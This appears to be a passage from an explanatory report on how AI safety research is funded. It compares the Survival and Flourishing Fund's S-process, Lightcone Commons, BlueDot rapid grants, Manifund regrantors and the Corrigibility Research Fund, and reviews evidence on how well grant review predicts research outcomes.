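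A long list can also guide donors who were not in the round, because it shows where the next million dollars would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended grants beyond the amount Tallinn was paying, so that other people could fund them.

The calculation works less well for a project that cannot start on half its budget. If $66,000 were useless to the lie detector team, the true value of their first dollar would be close to zero, and a program that compares only the value of the next dollar would never start funding them. Dana can get round this by giving every dollar up to $132,000 the same value, say 6. The program would then fund the whole lie detector straight after X's first $60,000, bringing the total spent to $192,000. But she has to know enough about the project to realise this is necessary.

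### How people can game it

The rule for sharing costs gives everyone a reason to hide what they like. If Dana knows that Evan will pay for X, she can leave it off her list. Evan then pays the whole $150,000, Dana pays the full $132,000 for the lie detector, and she has $68,000 left for a favourite project that Evan would never support. A funder can gain a similar advantage by bringing less money to the round. If A enters with $1m and gives away the other $1m privately, A's share of the first $100,000 for X falls from $66,667 to $50,000.

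Dana's trick could fail, because Evan may have the same idea and then X gets nothing. The trick is also hard to hide. Lightcone Commons by default shows each evaluator's list to all the funders and other evaluators, so anyone who has heard Dana praise X will notice that it is missing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), after four rounds as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent, but only by making it obvious. The fund also shuts out those who try.

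Lightcone Commons admits that its rule is imperfect but calls it "good enough". The rule's advantage is that the program can immediately recalculate what everyone else should pay when a funder joins, leaves or changes a budget. This tradeoff is reasonable among a few people who know one another and expect to meet again in the next round. It may work less well if the platform attracts many new donors, some of whom take part only once and have little reputation to lose.

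Applicants can also manipulate the process by asking for more than they need. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the full amount requested, and has enough money to fund each project until its next dollar is worth half as much as its first. Each project then gets half of what it requests, so the lie detector team would get $66,000 if they asked for $132,000, but $132,000 if they asked for $264,000. An evaluator can prevent this by working out how much the project needs, but that takes longer than using the amount requested.

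### Grants that the next round repays

A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, too long for someone who needs a salary. Both organisations therefore give some people a budget to make grants immediately and account for those grants in a later round.

Most recipients of the fund's speculation grants get the money within a month of approval. About 40 people, called speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away, according to Manifund. Their combined budget is about $20m, up from $4m when the programme started.

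The Survival and Flourishing Fund subtracts a project's speculation grant from whatever the evaluators later recommend. In the fund's 2023 round, Lightcone Infrastructure had a speculation grant of $250,000 and a final recommendation of $410,000, so it was due another $160,000. Recipients don't have to pay back the difference if a speculation grant exceeds the recommendation, so a speculator can give a project more than the evaluators think it deserves. The Topos Institute kept its $70,000 speculation grant even though the evaluators recommended only $4,000.

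A speculation grant is also the normal way into the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who receive one within two weeks of the deadline. Evaluators can add other applications but rarely do. More than 95% of the applications they assessed in past rounds had a speculation grant, but that figure leaves out applications they never assessed. The fund does not accept individuals without a fiscal sponsor, so the lie detector team would first have to find a charity to host them and then persuade one of the speculators to fund them.

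Lightcone Commons has a similar system of direct grants, but does not require applicants to get one. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards the project nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to give to others. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to refund part of a direct grant if the project narrowly missed getting funded in the round, and to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out well.

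Grantors are in effect betting on what the evaluators will think a few months later. This lets them act quickly without adding much to the total cost, because the round would have funded many of the same projects anyway. It also gives them a reason to avoid a project they admire but expect the evaluators to reject.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The fund divided its main 2026 round into three tracks. The Freedom Track was meant to prevent concentrations of authority, the Fairness Track was meant to help disadvantaged people benefit from AI, and the Main Track covered these aims and others. The estimates below come from the fund's announcement of the round, and the results are those Manifund reported as of mid-October.

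| Track | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | — | — | $10.40m |
| Total | 12 | $14m to $28m | $63.13m |

The Synthetic Mean Recommender appears, from its name, to be an artificial evaluator that averages the human evaluators' opinions. The total covers 115 grants. Much of the increase came from Moskovitz joining as a second funder, but Tallinn's $34.1m alone exceeded the top of the estimate.

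The three Freedom Track evaluators directed an average of about $10.4m each, more than four times the Main Track average. The most likely reason is that the funders preferred their choices, since funders in the S-process decide how much money each evaluator directs. The advertised budgets were therefore a poor guide for applicants. This probably did applicants little harm, because evaluators on every track could fund any application that had qualified for the main round.

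The evaluators had very little time for decisions of this size. According to Mowshowitz, the fund expected each of them to work about 30 hours, and more than 200 applications remained after the speculators had removed the rest. That allowed about nine minutes per application, with no time left for meetings. If all twelve evaluators had worked 30 hours, they would have recommended about $175,000 in grants per hour of work.

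Mowshowitz always spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. The fund's procedures required evaluators to return to every application more than once and do much of the work in small pieces. Nobody could keep 200 applications in mind, even with extensive notes, and Mowshowitz thought the process was breaking down under so many. Better software, including AI tools, had helped. The applications were good enough that Mowshowitz would happily have recommended far more money.

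Evaluators who are short of time fall back on rules of thumb. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) reviewed two earlier rounds and called substantial reliance on such rules inevitable, because evaluators could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. An evaluator in a hurry might favour a familiar team, a clear story or a friend's opinion. The calculation doesn't correct for this. If Dana gives the lie detector an 8, the program treats that number the same way whether she spent ten hours or nine minutes on the proposal.

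Fewer than 58% of the roughly 200 applications received a recommendation. The Alignment Project funded less than 7.5% of its applicants, but its figure includes everyone who applied, while the fund's evaluators saw few of the applications that speculators had rejected.

### What went wrong in 2026

Some projects that the evaluators recommended got no money through the fund. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to Manifund, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote on 9 September that the 2026 process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

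SFC invited outside organisations to join a new advisory panel and give their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, and nine agreed. They could give a positive or negative answer or abstain, and could add comments. The panel only advises, and SFC decides whether to object. SFC's early messages to evaluators and speculators had described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) called this a miscommunication, for which Ashkie took responsibility.

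SFC chose the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and it particularly values the opinions of those working in the same area as a proposed grant. Such organisations know the subject well, but some may compete with the applicant for money. Four have agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC usually tells evaluators and speculators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders can see who gave each opinion.

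The S-process was likely to need someone other than the evaluators to stop harmful projects, because one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to fund a project and the others cannot vote against it. SFC expects to refuse more AI grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes increasing chaos.

The fund can withdraw a recommendation after publishing it. On 3 October, three days after announcing the results, it withdrew one recommendation because it found public statements by the recipient objectionable. The recipient had already received a speculation grant.

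### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons kept the basic calculation but dropped many of the fund's rules. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their subject and don't have to attend meetings. This should ease the time problem described by Mowshowitz, who is also an evaluator there and plans to leave unfamiliar areas to others. The platform asks for more work from newcomers, at least 40 to 50 hours to begin with and 20 to 30 in each round.

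The application has four required sections: what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some logistical details. Applicants can keep editing it after submitting it. Individuals are eligible, and Lightcone Commons promises in *Apply for funding* to provide fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable. The lie detector team could therefore apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor.

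Staff read each application when it arrives and give it one to five stars. Evaluators see these ratings, along with a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote the text. One reader of the launch announcement asked whether the ratings would steer money towards the staff's preferences. They could, because evaluators are free to skip applications and, when busy, will probably skip those with the fewest stars first.

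Funders can also choose how much work to do. Lightcone Commons suggests two to three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about 10 hours to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 hours to select projects directly.

Funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. The platform expected its first round to distribute about $45m and had confirmed fifteen evaluators by 1 November, according to Manifund. If funders gave all of that money on the evaluators' advice and paid the full fee, the evaluators would share $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. The real amount will be lower, because large funders get a discount and the platform agreed to charge nothing on the money it received from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing.

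The fee helps recruit good evaluators, but it depends on how much money each evaluator attracts, not on whether the projects succeed. An evaluator who tells funders that little in the round deserves support will therefore earn less than one who recommends plenty.

The platform lets each funder see and respond to changes in the others' plans, so that they don't all wait for one another. Tallinn, for instance, offered $10m to the first round on condition that other funders put in another $10m. The round ends only when every funder has approved a final list of grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons will bar anyone who misses that deadline from all later rounds.

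No funder or evaluator can block somebody else's grant. The platform may refuse to send a payment through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly. Funders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund can do the same when SFC objects, so the practical difference may be small for a determined funder.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that the round's grants are decided. One of them is $275,000 for Manifold Markets, which runs a website for betting on future events, so the $45m is not all for AI safety research. The second round is due to close in mid-December. The platform had planned a round every three months but now aims for one every month, which Habryka hoped would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Applicants who met the Survival and Flourishing Fund's April deadline waited more than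 five months for results.

Researchers can apply to both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, but the two share some funders and evaluators. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both, and Mowshowitz was an evaluator for both in 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and is now one for Lightcone Commons. Habryka, who helped design the S-process, is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons and chooses the others, except those whom funders bring in themselves. If both turn down an applicant, some of the same people may have judged the application each time and not been persuaded.

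## Small fast grants and decisions by one person

A full round of the S-process, or the long inquiry behind a large grant, is too much work for a request of a few thousand dollars. Suppose a thorough inquiry takes 50 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $5,000. That is 0.5% of a $1m grant but 50% of a $10,000 grant.

Suppose also that 40% of proposals would waste the money and that the inquiry catches all of them. The $5,000 inquiry then saves an average of $400,000 on a $1m proposal but only $4,000 on a $10,000 one, a net loss of $1,000. It pays for itself only on requests above $12,500 ($5,000 divided by 0.4). Fifteen minutes of reading costs $25, which the funder recovers if the reading prevents one wasted $10,000 grant in every 400 proposals.

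This counts only wasted money. A harmful project can do far more damage than its grant is worth, and checking for harm may take as long for a small project as for a large one.

Large funders often find it hard to evaluate grants of $5,000 to $50,000 cost-effectively, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduced a new site for such grants. Funders that make these small grants save time by asking for less information, letting one person decide, inviting the public to help, or paying only for finished work.

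### BlueDot's 15-minute form

BlueDot Impact, which began by running courses on AI safety, now offers "rapid grants" of up to $20,000. Applicants describe their plan and budget on a form that takes about 15 minutes, and get a decision in five days on average. BlueDot Impact then pays a lump sum after any necessary checks. The lie detector team from the earlier sections could ask for $3,000 to run their two-week pilot, then use the result in an application for the full $132,000.

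In *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, BlueDot Impact says it looks for work already in progress, a specific cost holding it up, and a reason to think the work matters. At the time, the maximum grant was $10,000, and staff might arrange a short call for requests above $5,000.

By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m, an average of about $7,200. Few grants are likely to be close to that average, because it combines two very different programmes. The 1,181 rapid grants averaged just under $3,000. The other 95 were career transition grants, for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. These averaged about $59,500 and made up 62% of the money.

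Applicants for career transition grants fill in a 45-minute form and wait 12 days on average. A $5,000 inquiry would be only about 8% of the average grant, so cost is a weaker reason for a light review here.

The programme has grown quickly. In 2024, only people taking or helping to run a current BlueDot course could apply, and BlueDot reimbursed their expenses afterwards (BlueDot Impact, *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, 2024). BlueDot made 27 grants before 2026, worth $12,012 in total. In the 17 days to 1 November 2026, it made another 104 rapid grants, about six a day.

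BlueDot Impact no longer requires applicants to have taken a course, but it tells them that participants, alumni and active members of its community are more likely to get a grant. Staff have less to investigate with these applicants because they may already have seen them work. A capable applicant they don't know has to make a case in 15 minutes without that advantage.

Outsiders can't easily check how large the advantage is. Manifund found 851 rapid grants, worth $2.09m, in BlueDot's public list, which leaves out about 330 grants worth $1.4m. BlueDot does not appear to publish how many people it turns down.

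### Regrantors who decide alone

Manifund gives people called regrantors budgets to award as they see fit. An applicant posts a proposal on the site, and a regrantor who likes it can commit money and explain why in a public comment. Evaluators do not reassess the regrantor's choice later, whereas they do reassess the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants.

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1m, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. They made 146 of these, worth about $2m, in the latest cycle, from spring 2025 to mid-2026. The sums varied widely. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training programme, gave $900 for a student to present interpretability work at a conference. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave $200,000 to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, after asking it to apply.

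One person can act quickly because nobody else has to agree, but this also makes mistakes more likely. If ten regrantors look at a bad project and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A project that has been looking for money for a long time may therefore be one that many people have sensibly refused. Nanda considered this possibility before giving $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, and concluded that other funders had overlooked it.

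The ARM Fund, started by people from the Long-Term Future Fund, defends risky grants in *Our grantmaking process*. Like the Transformative AI Fund, it argues that a few large successes can justify many failures, and it adds that risky grants can teach funders something. The same team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted that such videos were useful.

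This is a good defence of grants that achieve nothing, but not of grants that do harm. In December 2025, three regrantors gave about $29,000 to a project on isolating a language model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The project aimed to make models safer, but someone still needed to check what it would release, even though the grant was small.

Regrantors can also favour people they know. Two regrantors who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure mentioned a possible conflict of interest in their comments. One, Lauren Mangla, said her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Such a comment lets readers judge the grant for themselves, but it doesn't stop the grant from being paid.

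Much of the money goes to organisations rather than unknown individuals. The eight largest projects received about $1.1m in the latest cycle, more than half the total. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers. But Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half the remaining budget.

Because regrantors can see one another's choices, they may also copy them. In March 2026, four of them gave $10,000 each to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI. They may have followed the first donor or agreed to split the cost.

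### A public round with three reviewers

In July 2026, grantmaking.ai tried making most of the process public. It had $1m from the donor Anton Makiievskyi and offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project. Three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, chose among the applications, most of which anyone could read and comment on. Manifund (2026) handled the payments and accepted individuals without a legal entity. Recipients agreed to publish quarterly updates.

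The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. They did this partly to find new grantmakers, since useful public comments would give people a record to show future donors.

The organisers screened out 143 of the 581 applications and funded 33 of the remaining 438, or 7.5%. Applicants who met the 13 July priority-review deadline were due an answer by 28 July, so the reviewers had about two weeks after that deadline to deal with hundreds of proposals. All three reviewers were already Manifund regrantors, so an applicant they had turned down there would be judged by the same people here.

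Before the results came out, one commenter warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first few comments or by well-known names, and suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately before the public discussion and comparing it with their opinion afterwards. The organisers agreed that this was a good idea. They had considered hiding the reviewers' private scores from one another but decided against it for this round. It is therefore impossible to tell from this round whether the comments improved the reviewers' decisions or just made them more alike.

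In a retrospective published on 14 August, the organisers said they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to finalise their plans, according to Manifund. They had hoped to give away about $1m a month if the first round went well, but by 1 November they had not announced a second round.

### One manager, 100 applications and an AI assistant

The Corrigibility Research Fund depends even more on one person. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The fund belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, but in practice its manager, the alignment researcher Max Harms, makes the decisions. In August 2026, Harms received more than 100 applications asking for about $2.5m in total and awarded $132,000 to eight of them.

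Harms described the process in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. After reading every application and rating about three-quarters of them "not promising", Harms gave 93 of them to Anthropic's model Claude, with a draft of the fund's methods, and asked for a separate rating. Claude's rating matched Harms's 73% of the time, but Harms pointed out that a program that always answered "not promising" would have matched more often.

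The disagreements were more useful. In 21% of cases, only one of the two thought the application was promising. Harms accepted Claude's rating in about two-thirds of these, which meant dropping roughly 9% of all the applications and reconsidering 4%. The whole process took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and Harms spent much of that time on other work. Claude could sometimes tell from Harms's email replies what Harms already thought, so the check wasn't fully independent.

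AI had also written many of the applications, and Harms counted obvious AI writing against an applicant. Such writing might mean only that the person was busy or spoke little English, but it might also mean that they had made little effort, could not tell how bad the text was, or had told an AI agent to find money. Harms admitted that this rule could hurt brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application, but saw no way to avoid this.

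Other funders also receive AI-generated applications. More than 200 of 1,334 applications to a journalism programme contained over 50% AI-generated text, according to Nieman Reports' *What I Learned From Reading 1,334 Grant Applications*. The programme had not set a rule on AI, so its reviewer read them all. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to start AI safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated.

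Short forms are particularly exposed to this because they are easy to fill in. UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020) reports that Fast Grants, a programme for urgent pandemic research, received more than 4,000 applications within a few days, and AI tools could not yet write a convincing application then. Now that an AI agent can complete a form in seconds, a well-written answer is weaker evidence that the applicant understands the work.

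Funders therefore have more reason to consider who the applicant is. Harms thought funders often learned more from this than from the application, but called the result a "streetlamp effect", in which well-known people get too much of the money and the field becomes insular. Two of the eight winners had first contacted Harms months earlier, after hearing a podcast interview. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, others had improved weak early proposals with Harms's feedback. The fund still gave grants to some newcomers, including $1,500 to a doctor for a pilot study.

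Harms accepted some risk of fraud, because a fund that never loses money to a dishonest applicant is probably refusing too many honest ones. Funders also refuse good projects when they have little time to assess them. Scott Alexander's grant programme, which covers many subjects besides AI, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. It turned down some great ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

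### Paying for finished work

A funder that pays for research after it is done doesn't have to guess whether the project will succeed. The Corrigibility Research Fund planned to spend about half of its 2026 money on prizes for research done that year, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). It awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December.

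Prizes suit people who already have a salary, such as professors, and students who would have done the work anyway. They can also reward work that a funder would be unlikely to commission. Harms set aside some of the prize money for a critic of corrigibility, according to a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*.

Prizes are much less useful to someone who has to pay rent while doing the research. An earlier competition, AI Alignment Awards, received 118 submissions and awarded prizes to 12. Five people or teams got $1,000 each, and seven got between $5,000 and $16,000. The total was at most $117,000, or less than $1,000 per submission. Somebody who spent a month on an entry could expect to earn far less than a normal salary, and would most likely earn nothing. Prize money also comes too late to pay a computing bill that is due before the experiment starts.

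Impact certificates are meant to solve this problem. An investor pays for the project at the start in return for a share of any later prize. In theory, investors would search for promising researchers whom funders had missed. Manifund tried impact certificates and found that investors did little of this searching, perhaps because the sums were small or because Manifund had not attracted expert investors.

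The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5m to $20m for starting inspections between frontier AI companies, and will also consider grants to help people prepare for these inspections.

Judging finished work is hard, though easier than judging a plan. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, put a dollar value on each of a group of forecasting projects and thought any of the figures could be off by a factor of two. In Manifold's *Austin's Scores*, Chen also admitted being influenced by how much time and money people had spent rather than by what they had achieved. Chen was more confident about the projects' ranking, which suggests that a judge can pick winners more reliably than set the size of their prizes.

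### What waiting costs

The times below come from Manifund's bulletin. Apart from BlueDot's two averages, they are the funders' own estimates or targets, and applicants may wait longer. The Falcon Fund is a Manifund programme led by Abramovitch, and the GTR AI Safety Fund is a German programme that opened in September 2026.

| Programme | Grant size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
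| Falcon Fund | mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | about 1 week |
| BlueDot career transition grants | up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | 21 days for a first response |
| BlueDot seed grants, for new projects | $20,000 to $200,000 | about 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | mostly under $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
| Foresight Institute's 2026 call | usually $30,000 to $100,000 | about 3 months after the deadline |

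An applicant who spends $3,000 a month on rent and food needs about $500 to wait five days for a decision and $9,000 to wait three months. Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round waited more than five months, which would cost the same person over $15,000, with no guarantee of a grant. People with savings or a partner's income can wait that long. Others have to keep a job and do the research in the evenings, or give up the research, so a slow funder unintentionally selects partly for wealth.

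Existing projects also run short of money while they wait for funding. In summer 2025, three Manifund regrantors gave about $18,000 to TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use, to keep it going until it could raise more. Another regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $150,000 in bridge funding to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney.

Fast grants are often too small to live on. One person who volunteered on AI safety projects alongside a full-time job told the organisers of grantmaking.ai that $5,000 would make no difference, but enough money to quit the job would. This person asked for a system that let several donors each pledge part of the sum and pay only if the total was high enough. The organisers recommended asking for the full amount needed, such as $30,000 for six months, and thought that a good applicant would find someone to pay all of it. Their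 round ended with 58 endorsed projects that it could not afford to fund, although they had believed when they gave this advice that there was more money than great applicants.

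## How well grant selection predicts good research

A funder may spend months on a proposal or only eight minutes. Judging whether it chooses well requires knowing what the funded researchers achieved, what they would have achieved without the grant, and what the rejected applicants would have done with the same money. Funders usually hear about their grantees' results but seldom learn the other two.

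Results also take years to appear. The lie detector team might finish a paper a year after getting its grant, and other researchers might need several more years to find out whether the probe is useful. If the funder refuses and the two researchers take other jobs, nobody can tell whether the project would have produced a good tool. The staff who judge a grant afterwards are often the ones who recommended it, so they have a reason to rate it favorably.

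Grantmakers give different accounts of what they miss. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that staff had looked for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, wrote that the same funder's governance team didn't have time to assess every proposal, so it regularly refused or left waiting some that might have met the bar. Both could be right, since the teams covered different subjects, but neither account lists projects that an outsider could check.

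Government science funders have much longer records, and researchers have studied them in more detail.

### Do reviewers agree with one another?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. They compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of the same 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

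NIH reviewers also meet to discuss their scores. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Discussion brought members of the same panel closer together but not the panels themselves, so a panel's consensus is weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

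In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists each scored three of 48 NIH proposals. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. For overall impact, the score that matters most in funding decisions, three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12.

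By a standard formula, if one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k reviewers' scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). An r of about 0.077 gives 0.2 for three reviewers and 0.5 for twelve. Low reliability also limits how well scores can predict later results, because the correlation between the two cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. With three reviewers, that limit is about 0.45, even if the reviewers are right on average.

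These experiments probably exaggerate the problem. NIH had eventually funded every proposal in them, some only after revision, so the reviewers saw no very weak work. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement on ordinary applications. Across 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, still below 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers who were always harsh or always generous explained only 3.1% of the disagreement, so a funder could not remove much of it by adjusting for each reviewer's habits.

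Reviewers agree more often on which applications to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 counted as rejections.

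### Do scores predict results?

Reviewers can disagree and still be useful on average. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a 2015 analysis that compared the review scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with the researchers' later output. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer related patents. The relationship held after controlling for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers apparently saw something that was not on a CV.

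Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20%, because NIH now rarely funds anything lower. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If a funder chose half of these grants by score, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% if the funder chose at random. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

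The two results are compatible. The original analysis included some grants with much worse scores, and it is easier to tell good from mediocre than good from very good. The analysts also asked different questions. Even in the best 20%, grants that scored ten percentile points better received about 96 more citations on average, which is a useful difference across thousands of grants. But citations for grants with similar scores had a standard deviation of about 600, so the score was little help in predicting how any one grant would do.

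Fang and colleagues found that grants scored in the top 2% earned significantly more citations than the rest. Reviewers may have recognised exceptional work, or well-known scientists may have attracted both high scores and citations.

Neither analysis covers rejected applications, and citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. The evidence still gives funders a reason to use reviewers to remove weak proposals and to put less trust in their ranking of the good ones. An open AI safety call probably attracts more weak and irrelevant proposals than NIH does, so removing them may be more valuable there.

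### Drawing lots among good proposals

If reviewers cannot rank the good proposals, a funder could choose among them at random. Fang and colleagues recommended this for the best 20% of proposals at NIH, and noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its programmes.

A German funder tried holding a lottery before peer review, so that reviewers read only the applications it selected. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that the whole process cost 68% less than ordinary review. Compared with an earlier procedure, submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects led by women rose by 23%. About half of applicants preferred the new system. These are good reasons to consider a lottery, but they don't show whether the funded research was better or worse.

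A randomised trial could test whether a committee chooses better research than a lottery does. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines one for a British health research programme. Outside reviewers would first decide which proposals were good enough to fund. A lottery would then choose among some of these proposals, and a committee would choose among the rest. Researchers would compare the two groups by the benefit to patients per pound spent. The design is only a thought experiment, and some applicants might refuse to take part. An AI safety funder would also need a substitute for patient benefit, because nobody can measure how many disasters a paper prevented.

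### Reviews of past AI safety grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 grants from two of the fund's rounds, at least two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
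| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The figure would be 74% if the six grants with unknown outcomes had all done so too. Those six received 36% of the money, more than any other group in the table.

Sempere relied mostly on short internet searches and consulted few other people. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work. Not all the grants were for research. One paid for Robert Miles's videos, whose average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but could not tell whether the viewers had become researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant supported a community centre in Moscow, and much of the evidence for its success came from its organiser.

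Sempere's review did not include rejected applicants, so even a perfect record among grantees would not have shown that the fund chose well. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review. Most of the individual assessments remain private because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

Applicants who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. Scott Alexander similarly noticed in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which followed about $3m of grants on many subjects, that people with good credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. Reviewers also find a track record easier to judge. In the experiment that Forscher and colleagues analysed, reviewers agreed more about the applicant's merit than about any other criterion. But people with strong records also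 have the best chance of finding money elsewhere, so their success is weaker evidence that the grant made a difference.

Alexander was least sure about the science grants. Many recipients had published papers, but it was hard to say whether anything useful had changed as a result.

Employment is easier to measure than scientific value. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Hazell cites this figure as evidence of good grantmaking. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, which has grown a great deal since then. But MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so many of those it accepts might have found such jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

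Open Philanthropy has also checked its staff's predictions about grants, such as whether a grantee would hire two researchers within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported results for 743 predictions across all its causes. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.217. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Events happened about as often as staff predicted, except that staff were overconfident when almost certain. They were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

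The staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes and usually scored their own, so the result could understate or overstate their forecasting ability. They made forecasts only for grants the funder approved. Meeting every milestone also doesn't show that a project was worth funding.

### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Funders often defend their records by citing successes. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to researchers planning a six-month project on how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The group became Timaeus, which announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

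Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grant as an investment in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's grant, its share is $32m, or 53 times what it raised in 2023. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6m, more than the $5.2m Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

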